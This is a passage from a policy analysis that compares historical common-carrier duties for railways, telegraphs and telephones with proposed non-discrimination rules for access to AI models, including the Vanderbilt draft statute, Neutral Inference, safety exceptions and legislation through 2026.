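The settlement worked well partly because the local companies no longer had a long-distance business to favor. Equal access was also fairly easy to test, since anyone could count digits or listen to a call. Neither advantage existed when the Telecommunications Act of 1996, the law at issue in *Trinko*, made local companies lease parts of their networks to direct competitors. Yoo points out that these leases covered parts deep inside the network, which made the connections complex.

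### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should not block, slow or favor particular websites and apps. *Network Rules* (Crawford, 2007) describes the fear behind it. An executive at the telephone company BellSouth had said the company should be able to charge Yahoo to make Yahoo's site load faster than Google's. A few providers did block or slow traffic. In 2005 the FCC stopped a small telephone company from blocking internet calls, and in 2008 it ordered the cable company Comcast to stop interfering with file sharing.

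In 2015 the FCC declared broadband companies to be common carriers. It banned blocking, deliberate slowing and paid priority, and set a general standard of conduct for disputes the bans did not cover. It did not set prices in advance. A new majority at the FCC repealed the rules in December 2017, and a later majority restored them in April 2024.

The restored rules never took effect. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended them, then struck them down in January 2025. It held that broadband is an information service under the 1996 Act, so the FCC could not treat broadband companies as common carriers. The court interpreted the Act itself because the Supreme Court had recently told judges not to defer to agencies on unclear laws. California's 2018 net neutrality law is still in force, after another appeals court refused to block it in 2022. Washington State has a similar law.

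Economists disagree about whether net neutrality rules reduce investment. Wolfgang Briglauer and three colleagues compared OECD countries and estimated in 2022 that the rules reduced investment in fiber networks by 22 to 25 percent. Christopher Hooton, who had worked for a trade group of internet companies, found no effect on investment in the United States. The American evidence is hard to interpret because the 2015 rules lasted only three years and companies had good reason to expect their repeal.

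Internet providers have rarely blocked traffic outright, with or without the rules, but they have slowed it more often. David Choffnes of Northeastern University and his colleagues created an app that replays recorded video traffic, then sends the same data scrambled so that the network can't recognize it. In 2019 they reported that the main American mobile companies slowed video at all hours, not only when their networks were busy, and slowed some video services but not others. Cheaper plans with lower video quality explain some of this, but not why competing services were treated differently.

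### How model access compares

Yoo concludes that common carriage works best for a standard product with simple connections to other products, stable technology, a finished network and steady demand. The four episodes suggest that regulators also need to see how a company treats its own business. Long-distance telephone service in the 1980s met most of these conditions, but model access meets few.

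| Condition | Long-distance connections | Model access |
|---|---|---|
| Stable service | Basic calls changed slowly | New models every few months |
| Measurable quality | Digits dialed, delays, sound | Speed, errors, limits, features and the quality of answers |
| Comparable customers | Competitors needed much the same connection | Volume, tasks and risk of misuse vary widely |
| Visibility | Published rates and a supervising judge | Private contracts and usage records |
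| Capacity | A largely finished local network | Scarce chips that also train new models |

#### Stability and demand

If a commission took a year to set a model's price, the provider might retire the model before the commission finished. Demand is also hard to predict. In one of Yoo's examples, a small telephone company attracted free chat and conference lines, and its incoming calls rose from 15,000 to 6.4 million minutes in five months. Regulators had approved its fee per minute on the assumption of low volume, so it collected at least $10 million more than expected. A popular new coding agent could similarly make a model's regulated price wrong by raising demand far above what regulators had assumed.

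*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that the structure of the industry is stable enough to regulate even though the technology changes quickly. This is a good argument for some duties, such as a ban on cutting off customers because they compete with the provider, which would make as much sense for next year's model as for this one. The argument is weaker for price controls and detailed quality standards, which depend on the model.

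#### Quality and price

Yoo cites an international standard under which an ordinary telephone call needs a delay of less than 300 milliseconds. Broadband varies at least in capacity, delay, steadiness and reliability. Models also vary in how well they reason, how much text they can use and which requests they refuse.

In Besanson's model, a price cap could lead a provider to degrade its service, and something similar happened in American cable television. Studies found that price controls reduced bills but led companies to change what they offered, and that prices rose after adjusting for quality. A model provider could also raise the cost of a task without changing its price per token, as Google's move to Gemini 4 Carbon may do.

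A rule that required only equal prices would have the opposite weakness. Yoo explains that a company can charge its own subsidiary and its competitors the same high price, because the parent gains what the subsidiary loses. Suppose again that a model costs $3 a month per user to run and the rest of a coding tool costs $5. If the provider charges every tool $15 for the model and sells its own tool for $18, a competitor that matches that price loses $2 per user. The provider's tool also loses $2 on paper, but the company earns $12 on the model, for an overall profit of $10. The competitor can avoid the loss only by buying another provider's model, making a tool for which users will pay more, or persuading a regulator to limit the model's price.

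#### Comparing customers

The 1887 law compared customers who shipped similar goods under similar conditions. Two coding tools can each send a billion tokens a month and cost the provider different amounts, because one repeats text the provider has cached and the other sends all its requests at the busiest hour. A regulator would have to allow for those differences without letting providers use every difference to justify unequal treatment.

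Equal-treatment rules are particularly difficult to apply to individually negotiated contracts. Yoo describes a case where a court treated a package tailored to a large telephone customer as a separate product, so other customers could not use it as a basis for comparison. If regulators treated large AI contracts the same way, an equal-treatment rule would mainly cover small customers on standard terms. If they banned such contracts, companies like Cursor and GitHub could lose discounts and privacy terms they had negotiated.

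#### Scarce capacity

A duty of equal treatment can still apply during a shortage. The 1906 amendments, reproduced in Chest of Books' *The Interstate Commerce Act*, required a railway to supply cars "to the best of its ability without discrimination". When there were too few cars, railways divided them among coal mines according to how much each mine could produce. The Illinois Central did not count the cars it sent to collect fuel for its own engines, so the mines that sold it fuel got more than their share. The Interstate Commerce Commission ordered the railway to count them, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1910.

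A model provider could follow a similar rule. If its own products and outside customers together needed 120 units of computing and it had 100, everyone would get five sixths of what they needed. But regulators would have to check that nobody had exaggerated their needs. They would also have to decide whether the chips used to train the next model count as part of the shared supply. No similar question arose with coal cars, because railways did not use them to develop better railways.

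Capacity is also still growing, and Yoo argues that sharing duties do more harm when companies still have to invest. High prices during a shortage encourage companies to build more, and a price cap would weaken that incentive. Equal rationing without a price cap would do less damage, but *Trinko*'s objection that sharing discourages investment would still apply.

#### Visibility

The railway commission could inspect accounts, and Judge Greene could hear complaints from companies that knew exactly what connection they were entitled to. A regulator of foundation models could send matched requests, as Besanson proposed and as Choffnes and his colleagues did with video, but it would also need the provider's records.

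### Indifferent carriage and the duty to refuse misuse

In 1866 the express company Wells Fargo carried a box from New York to San Francisco. When it arrived leaking an oily liquid, an employee opened it with a mallet and chisel. It contained nitroglycerine, then almost unknown to the public, and the explosion killed everyone present. In *The Nitro-glycerine Case* (1872), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Wells Fargo was not liable for the damage to neighboring tenants' premises. A carrier did not have to know what was in a package, and could not demand to know before accepting it unless something looked suspicious.

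Telegraph companies received similar protection. In *O'Brien v. Western Union Telegraph Co*, Judge Calvert Magruder (1940) considered a 1,461-word telegram that attacked a candidate for the US Senate. Western Union's Boston offices had handled 72,626 messages that day. Magruder wrote that if clerks had to decide which messages were libelous, they would delay or refuse some that people had a right to send. A company could be liable for routine transmission only in rare cases, such as when an employee knew that the sender was acting in bad faith.

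*Equal Access to Electronic Networks* (1992) suggests that computer networks could choose between two roles. A network that accepted everyone's messages would have the protection of a carrier. One that selected messages would have the free-speech rights of a publisher, but could be liable for what it published.

Model providers fit neither role well. Western Union delivered its customers' words, while a model writes new ones. The Communications Act defines telecommunications as sending information "without change in the form or content", and a model's answer clearly falls outside that definition. Western Union was protected mainly because its clerks lacked the time to screen messages. That reason applies less to model providers, which already screen requests with software.

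Governments and the public also expect providers to refuse some requests. A company that sold working attack code to anyone who paid would meet a common carrier's duty to serve everyone, but it would endanger the public. If a law imposed that duty on providers and gave them full immunity from liability, they would have less reason to pay for good safeguards. Without immunity, they might have to pay for harm done by customers they had wanted to turn away.

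Railways have faced the second problem. Chlorine can kill people for miles around if a tank car breaks open, and in 2009 Union Pacific objected to carrying it from Utah to distant customers in Texas and Louisiana. It argued that the customers could buy chlorine closer to home. The federal railway regulator ordered it to quote a price anyway. Railways have asked for limits on their liability for carrying such cargo, arguing that a single accident could bankrupt them.

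But carriers never had to carry everything. The U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Minnesota (1900) said that a telegraph company could not act as a censor but could refuse a message that was obscene or clearly libelous on its face. Less than three months after the San Francisco explosion, Congress required shippers to label nitroglycerine and banned it from passenger ships and trains, regardless of who sent it. A similar rule for models could forbid help with certain cyberattacks, or limit it to vetted users, without allowing a provider to refuse ordinary programming work because it distrusted or competed with the customer.

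Some dangers depend on the customer, and a carrier could sometimes refuse a person who had done nothing illegal. In *Jencks v. Coleman* (1835), the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Rhode Island said that steamboats between Providence and New York had to carry anyone they had room for, unless there was a reasonable objection to that person. Jencks worked for a stagecoach line and went aboard to find passengers for it. The steamboat's owners had an arrangement with a competing line and refused to carry him, and they won. A model provider could make a similar argument against a competitor that used the provider's model to train another one. If an access rule allowed any "reasonable" objection, the provider could also try the argument against a coding tool that had only taken some of the provider's customers.

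## Designing a non-discrimination duty for model access

An access rule has to separate reasonable refusals from unreasonable ones, and the two fullest proposals do this differently. In January 2026, Ramzanali and Rajan published a draft statute that would bind every provider from the start. In February, Besanson and Celani proposed Neutral Inference, a set of duties that would apply only to providers that meet certain conditions. Besanson added rules for restricted tiers in April.

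### The Vanderbilt draft statute

Ramzanali and Rajan wrote their draft for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research center. They modeled its general rule on the section of the Communications Act of 1934 that forbids telephone companies from discriminating unreasonably. A provider could not make "any unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in prices, speed, rate limits, reliability or available model versions. The word "unreasonable" would let courts allow some differences in treatment, such as a volume discount or a refusal to serve a criminal.

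The bans on specific practices are less flexible.

| A provider may not | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Bundle model access with a product the model doesn't need | Could cover a subscription that combines a chatbot with a coding tool, even if customers can also buy them separately |
| Favor its own products, investors, investments or partners when computing is scarce | Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, so any priority for them is suspect |
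| Charge customers for switching or for using several models | A discount for loyal customers has a similar effect but may not count as a charge |
| Use nonpublic information from a customer's app to compete with it | Hard to prove without the provider's internal records |
| Make access depend on any of these practices | Inherits the difficulties above |

Providers would also have to publish their prices, including discounts, and their policies on refusing service and setting priorities. A startup could then see what GitHub pays and ask for the same. But competing providers would also see these prices, which could help them avoid undercutting one another, as published rates once helped railways do.

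The draft has no size threshold. Its definition of a foundation model covers any component that uses AI and statistical techniques to turn inputs into outputs, so a spam filter would qualify. Cursor could also count as a provider, because it offers users both its own models and other companies'. Since Cursor sells those models together with an editor, the ban on bundles could restrict one of the companies the draft is supposed to protect. Elsewhere, Ramzanali and Rajan describe the rule as applying to companies that offer outside developers an API. Adding that condition to the definition would solve much of the problem.

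### Neutral Inference and its triggers

Under Besanson and Celani's proposal, a designated provider could not give its own products materially better service than similar outside customers, after allowing for differences in cost and risk. It would publish typical and worst-case delays, error rates and rate limits so that auditors could check compliance. When its assistant chose a tool for a user, the provider would record the eligible tools, the one chosen, and whether a business relationship influenced the choice. It would also have to offer fair and non-discriminatory terms, which in the April version means that it may not charge rivals more than customers who don't compete with it, or punish customers for using several models.

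April's fourth duty covers restricted tiers, subject to the conditions from the earlier discussion of Project Glasswing. Besanson also added a ban on steering users to the provider's own tools when others are "objectively superior". That test would be very hard to apply to a tool that drafts contracts, though easy to apply to a calculator.

A provider takes on these duties only if it meets four conditions at once. Besanson scores each on a scale from 0 to 1.

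| Condition | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic, coding tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers depend on the model (above 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Provider competes with its customers (above 0.5) | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Measured gap in service quality (above 0.1) | None measured; 0.27 in the model | None measured; 0.20 in the model | None measured |
| Switching is costly (above 0.5) | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
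| Besanson's conclusion | Designate | Designate | Monitor |

On the evidence of April 2026, neither Google nor OpenAI met all four conditions, although Besanson finds that both did. The third condition requires either a measured gap or a restricted tier with an index above 0.2. No gap had been measured. Besanson's gaps of 0.27 and 0.20 come from the formal model, whose published inputs cannot produce them. Those inputs also give an index of only 0.03 for Google and 0.04 for OpenAI. Anthropic's coding business did not clearly meet the second condition, because its score was exactly 0.50.

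The third condition is also circular. A provider has no duty to treat customers equally until someone has measured unequal treatment, but measuring it properly requires records that an undesignated provider has no duty to share. It would be better to require every large provider to report its service quality first, and then use the reports to decide which providers need stricter duties.

### Who counts as similar, and how similar is enough

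Neither proposal defines "similarly situated". The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* explains that a provider could sell several levels of service but could not discriminate among customers within a level. A provider could get around this by creating a level that only its own product can qualify for, such as one that gives a 40 percent discount to any customer that commits to spending $2 billion a year. If such a commitment saves the provider 10 percent, the provider could easily justify a 10 percent discount but would need to explain the other 30 percentage points.

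A workable definition would treat two customers as similar if they buy the same service in similar volumes, at similar times and for similar periods, and pose a similar risk of misuse. A customer would not count as different merely because it competes with the provider, uses other models, or is owned by a rival.

#### The provider's own product

The Vanderbilt draft covers customers that the provider owns or operates. But Claude Code is an Anthropic product, not a company that buys from Anthropic, so Anthropic could argue that it has no such customer. A statute should avoid this loophole as Besanson and Celani do, by comparing outside customers directly with the provider's own products.

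Counting the provider's product as a customer would have a large effect on subscriptions. Say the average subscriber to a provider's coding tool pays $100 a month and uses tokens that would cost $150 through the API. An independent tool that pays API prices and charges $100 loses $50 on each similar user. Under a rule of equal charges, the provider would have to raise the subscription price, lower the API price, or offer independent tools a comparable bulk deal. Neither proposal discusses this, although it may matter more to independent coding tools than a small difference in speed.

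#### Scarce capacity

The Vanderbilt draft forbids a provider from favoring its own products and partners during a shortage, but doesn't say how to divide the available capacity. Dividing it in proportion to each customer's recent use is simple and makes exaggerated requests pointless. It also shuts out startups with no recent use, so the provider would need to set aside a share for new customers, perhaps 10 percent. Customers who want certainty could buy reserved capacity, as long as the provider offered it to all of them on the same terms. The draft covers resources used to make a model available, which probably leaves out chips used for training. A provider could therefore create a shortage by moving chips to its next model, but its own coding tool would have to share in that shortage.

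#### Tolerance in an audit

In April, Besanson suggested tolerating a gap of about 0.10 to 0.15 on the service quality index, partly because measurements are imprecise and partly to preserve the incentive to invest. This range is not derived from the model, which establishes only that the best tolerance is above zero. Besanson and Celani proposed a different tolerance in February, a 15 percent difference in delays or refusals. A fall from 0.40 to 0.30 on the quality index is within the April range, but it is a 25 percent drop.

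Small differences take many requests to detect. If a provider's own product rejects 2 percent of requests for lack of capacity and its API rejects 2.3 percent, the API's rejection rate is 15 percent higher. With 1,000 requests through each, chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.65 percentage points, about twice the real one. Auditors would need roughly 37,000 requests through each channel for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and more if rejections cluster at busy times. A regulator could afford this many requests, but a startup probably could not.

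A fixed tolerance also lets a provider slow its rivals up to the limit without consequences, and a slight slowdown can be the most profitable kind. Providers should therefore have to explain any gap above the threshold. If auditors prove that a smaller gap is real, persistent and unjustified, the provider should still have to close it.

### Why $66 billion is an illustration

Besanson's estimate that unequal service causes $66 billion in harm a year depends on an assumed loss per person. In the middle case, the loss is $18 for each ChatGPT user and $12 for each Google or Microsoft user. It is about $8 for every user in the low case and about $25 in the high case.

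| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published total | $35 billion | $66 billion | $95 billion |
| Users multiplied by the stated loss per person | $51 billion | $82 billion | $159 billion |

Even with the multiplication corrected, the result is not an estimate, because nobody has measured the loss per person for AI. Besanson used other digital services as a guide to that number. The range comes from varying only that number, so it leaves out the possibility that providers treat everyone equally and the loss is zero.

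The calculation also counts the wrong people. Its five billion Google users use Google's own products, which get the better service in Besanson's theory. The harm would fall mainly on people who use competing applications, or who would have used them if those applications had been better. The total also counts many people three times, because they use Google, ChatGPT and Microsoft Office.

Besanson's illustrative net gain from Neutral Inference, $40 billion to $55 billion a year, is lower than its assumptions imply. Subtracting the assumed 10 to 20 percent for lost innovation from $66 billion leaves $53 billion to $59 billion.

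### A safety exception that permits refusal

The Vanderbilt draft introduces its exceptions with the words "Nothing in this section shall be construed to require a covered entity to". This works for the first exception, under which a provider need not give access to companies that are controlled by foreign adversaries or on certain government lists. But the safety exception completes the sentence with "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". As printed, this means only that the section does not require providers to protect against such activity, and it does not permit them to refuse a customer in order to do so.

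Ramzanali and Rajan clearly intended the second meaning, since their paper calls for exceptions for misuse that creates fraud or security risks. A court might reach the same result by finding that it is reasonable to refuse to help a criminal. But a customer's lawyer could point out that Congress had expressly allowed providers to refuse foreign adversaries and had made no such exception for suspected attackers.

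Changing "require" to "prohibit" for this exception would create the opposite problem. Almost any customer poses some security risk, so a provider could use the exception to drop a competitor. A clause along these lines would be safer:

1. A provider may refuse, limit or monitor access if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the access would contribute to serious harm, illegal activity, an attack on its systems, or the copying of its models in breach of published terms.
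2. The provider must have evidence about the conduct of the customer, its owners or its users, or about the danger of the capability requested. It must restrict access no more than the risk requires.
3. The provider must apply the same standard to its own products and to other customers who pose a similar risk.
4. Competing with the provider, or belonging to a company that does, is not in itself evidence of risk.
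5. In an emergency, the provider may act without notice. It must give written reasons within two business days, either to the customer or, if that would increase the danger, to the reviewing panel alone.
6. A provider that acts in good faith owes no damages under this law for a mistaken restriction, but it must restore access if the panel orders it to.

"Reasonable grounds" is a low standard, but it suits a short suspension. Suppose an attacker would do $50 million of damage, while a mistaken ten-day suspension would cost an honest customer $200,000. Suspending a customer is worthwhile if the chance that it is an attacker exceeds about 0.4 percent. But if the provider suspends customers who each have a 1 percent chance of being attackers, about 99 out of 100 will be innocent, so suspended customers need a quick way to regain access. A permanent ban that would cost an honest customer $5 million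 is justified only if the chance of an attack exceeds about 9 percent. The panel should therefore ask for stronger evidence the longer a restriction lasts.

### Who would decide, and how quickly

Ramzanali and Rajan would let Congress choose the enforcer. They suggest the FTC, the FCC or a new digital regulator, and also raise the possibility of lawsuits by states and private parties. Besanson and Celani want fast dispute resolution, temporary orders and penalties tied to revenue from inference, but they don't name an enforcer or set a deadline.

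One option is a small standing panel of engineers and lawyers at the FTC. On questions about dangerous capabilities, it could consult the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that already works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The panel would make a provisional ruling within ten business days of a complaint and a final one within 60 days. Either side could appeal the final ruling to a court.

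During those ten days before the ruling, the provider should keep supplying an existing customer on the old terms if the dispute is commercial, but the restriction should stay in place if the dispute is about safety. Some providers would then call every cut-off a safety measure, so the panel should check within three business days whether there is any real evidence of danger. A provider that knowingly made a false claim would lose its protection from damages.

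### Three cases

| Case | Vanderbilt draft | Neutral Inference | Suggested clause and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | Cut-off illegal, according to its drafters | No duty, because Anthropic would not be designated | Supply continues during the review; OpenAI's expected ownership is not enough |
| Cursor | Cut-off probably illegal, unless distrust of SpaceX is reasonable | Cut-off probably barred if OpenAI is designated | OpenAI must show evidence and explain why stricter terms would not work |
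| Suspected attacker | Refusal probably legal, but the safety clause doesn't help | Refusal probably legal as abuse prevention | Immediate suspension, then review |

The proposals disagree most about Windsurf, the case that Ramzanali and Rajan use to argue for a rule. Their draft would have barred Anthropic from cutting Windsurf off on the ground that a competitor might buy it. Anthropic could have cited the shortage of computing power to cut every similar customer's supply by the same proportion, but not to withdraw nearly all of Windsurf's. Under Neutral Inference, Anthropic would have had no duty to supply Windsurf. In April 2026, Besanson recommended only monitoring Anthropic's coding business, and Claude Code was just weeks old when Windsurf lost its access. Waiting for evidence of dependence and discrimination spares new businesses from regulation, but it would have left Windsurf without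 help.

OpenAI is on Besanson's list for designation, so both proposals could cover its notice to Cursor. Neither specifies how much evidence of likely copying would justify a refusal. Under the suggested clause, OpenAI could rely on what it said about SpaceX's past breaches. It would still have to show that monitoring and stricter contract terms would not be enough, which would be difficult because it accepted stronger protections three months later.

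In the third case, a hypothetical new customer describes itself as a security testing company. Its requests first involve a practice network, then the live systems of a hospital that has not hired it. The customer is on no government list, so the Vanderbilt draft's clearest exceptions don't apply. The provider would have to rely on the word "unreasonable", and if private parties could sue, its lawyers might advise it to wait for more evidence. Besanson expressly allows abuse prevention as an exception to equal service quality, but not to fair terms. Under the suggested clause, the provider could stop the requests at once and give its reasons only to the panel. If the customer turned out to have the hospital's written permission, the panel could restore its access within days.

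### Objections and replies

Abbott and Marar argue that making companies share training data would raise costs for those that build large platforms and discourage them from improving their platforms. They think existing antitrust remedies are enough. A duty to sell model access on equal terms is milder than forced data sharing, because the provider still sets the price and would lose only the extra profit from treating competitors worse. That profit may help pay for the next model, though nobody has measured how much. A rule could preserve some of it by letting a provider offer new features in its own product first for a fixed period, such as 30 days.

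A non-discrimination duty could protect incumbents, because large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. If reports and audits cost $1 million a year, that would be a fifth of the revenue of a laboratory that earns $5 million, but about 0.003 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which Besanson puts at $30 billion for March 2026. The Vanderbilt draft would burden both companies, so it needs a threshold, such as $1 billion a year in revenue from selling model access.

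A provider that has to supply a competing laboratory may find its outputs used to train a rival model, a practice known as distillation. The Vanderbilt draft has no exception for distillation, and its exception for "illegal activity" may not cover a breach of contract. A provider should be able to ban customers from training competing models on its outputs, as long as the ban applies to everyone. It should also be able to check compliance, for example by having an independent auditor examine how a customer's parent company stores outputs. A determined rival could still copy the model through other accounts, but it could do that without an access rule too.

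**Free speech.** US providers may argue that a duty to serve violates the First Amendment. xAI has made a related argument against Colorado's AI law, saying the law would force it to change what Grok writes, according to the tracker *ai state legislation*. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made cable companies carry local television stations, but in 2024 it treated a social network's selection of posts as protected expression. A rule that makes a provider sell the same model to two coding companies on the same terms doesn't control what the model writes, so it has a good chance of being upheld. A rule that forces a provider to answer requests its use policy prohibits would be more likely to be struck down. So would Besanson's ban on steering, because recommending a tool looks more like expressing an opinion than connecting a customer to a network does.

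A non-discrimination duty could weaken screening, because a provider that fears lawsuits may accept customers it would otherwise refuse. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies. If Congress passed both that bill and an access law, a provider could be sued for serving a dangerous customer and for refusing an honest one. The access law should therefore state that the safety duty comes first. The good-faith protection would reduce the remaining pressure to accept customers, though some providers would probably still become more cautious about refusing large customers with good lawyers.

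### Lighter and heavier remedies

Congress could also choose a simpler rule, requiring providers to give at least 90 days' notice before they cut off a customer or retire a model, with an exception for safety. This would have helped in the best-known cases. OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed about five weeks after Anthropic withdrew Windsurf's capacity, so with 90 days' notice the reason for the cut-off would have disappeared before it took effect. Cursor would have had two more weeks than OpenAI first offered. The main drawback is that providers would have to keep chips available for customers and models they want to drop.

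| Remedy | What it would do for developers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days' notice | Time to test and move to another model | Doesn't stop slower service |
| Reasons and appeal | A chance to correct mistakes | Needs a fast and expert panel |
| Portability standards | Cheaper connections and easier transfer of prompts and examples | Models still behave differently |
| Open weights | A fallback that no provider can switch off | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |
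| Public provision | A supplier with no competing products | Expensive to keep near the frontier |
| Structural separation | Removes the motive to favor the provider's own application | Loses the benefits of joint design |

A right to reasons and appeal would work well with a notice period, because an appeal panel could rule before the customer lost access. The right would also produce a record of how often providers cut customers off and why.

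Greater portability would only modestly limit what a provider can charge. In the earlier example, a developer faced switching costs of $600,000, including $150,000 for rewriting prompts and tools. If common standards halved the rewriting cost, the largest markup the provider could charge would fall only from 25 to about 22 percent. The standards would not reduce the cost of testing the new model.

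Governments could pay for open-weight models or run a public model service. Either would limit how badly a provider could treat developers whose products don't need the strongest model. A coding tool whose competitors use the newest closed models would gain little unless the public model kept up with those models. Open release is also a poor option for models with dangerous cybersecurity abilities, while a public service could at least check its customers.

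Structural separation would bar a company from owning both a model and applications that compete with its customers. Besanson regards it as a last resort because it would eliminate the savings from running both together. It also would not have addressed the reasons the providers gave in the two leading cases. Anthropic didn't want to supply OpenAI, a competing model maker, and would have had that reason even if it didn't own Claude Code. OpenAI objected to SpaceX's conduct, not to Cursor's competition with Codex.

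Requirements for notice, reasons and an appeal are the best place to start. They can be applied without defining a market or comparing the service that two different products receive, and they would show whether unequal treatment is common enough to justify a broader duty.

### Bills and commitments up to December 2026

No known bill in Congress had adopted the Vanderbilt draft by early December 2026. The most similar bill is the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar reintroduced in June. Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026) explains that the bill would stop large platforms from favoring their own products, applying their terms unequally in ways that materially harm competition, or using a business's private data to compete with it. Replit, which makes an independent coding tool, endorsed the bill.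 The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and more than 30 other groups objected that it singles out companies by size without requiring proof of market power.

The bill covers platforms owned by companies with at least $175 billion in average annual revenue and monthly users equal to 34 percent of Americans over 12. Google is large enough, but it is unclear whether its model API would count as a covered platform. OpenAI and Anthropic, with annualized revenues of about $25 billion and $30 billion early in the year, fall far short of the revenue threshold. The bill would therefore not have applied to either company that cut off or threatened to cut off a coding tool.

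California considered a similar ban for platforms worth at least $1 trillion with 100 million monthly US users. *California's Push to Rein in Big Tech Falters with BASED Act Defeat* (Kleinbrodt, Brass and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill stalled on a 3–3 committee vote in April. Another California bill, the COMPETE Act, would for the first time extend the state's antitrust law to anticompetitive conduct by a single company (Gibson Dunn, *Latest California Antitrust Proposal Fails While Others Remain Under Consideration*). It is less specific than a neutrality rule but could reach smaller providers. A U.S. House draft from June would freeze some state AI laws for three years, so a state that passed its own neutrality rule might have to argue that the rule governs how companies sell models, not how they develop them.

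Other federal proposals focus on disclosure. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) describes a bill under which the FTC would set standards for what companies disclose about training data and methods. In September, Gold (2026) reported on a Senate disclosure measure that the FTC would also enforce. Developers could learn more about a model from these disclosures but would gain no right to keep using it.

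Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed the strictest option. Her October framework would require every AI company to hold a federal charter and would impose structural separation (Swenson, 2026, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*). Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, compares this split to the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Because the split is between AI infrastructure and AI systems, it would affect Amazon and Microsoft more clearly than Anthropic's ownership of Claude Code.

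The European Commission decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI, according to *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026). Tom Wheeler chaired the FCC when it adopted the 2015 net neutrality rules.

Providers could also adopt a neutrality rule voluntarily. Ramzanali and Rajan doubt that they would without political pressure, and note that self-regulation often fails to uncover violations. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish minimum notice periods for retiring models, and they could promise the same notice to customers they want to drop. Developers could enforce such a promise if it appeared in the contract and the provider could not withdraw it on 30 days' notice.
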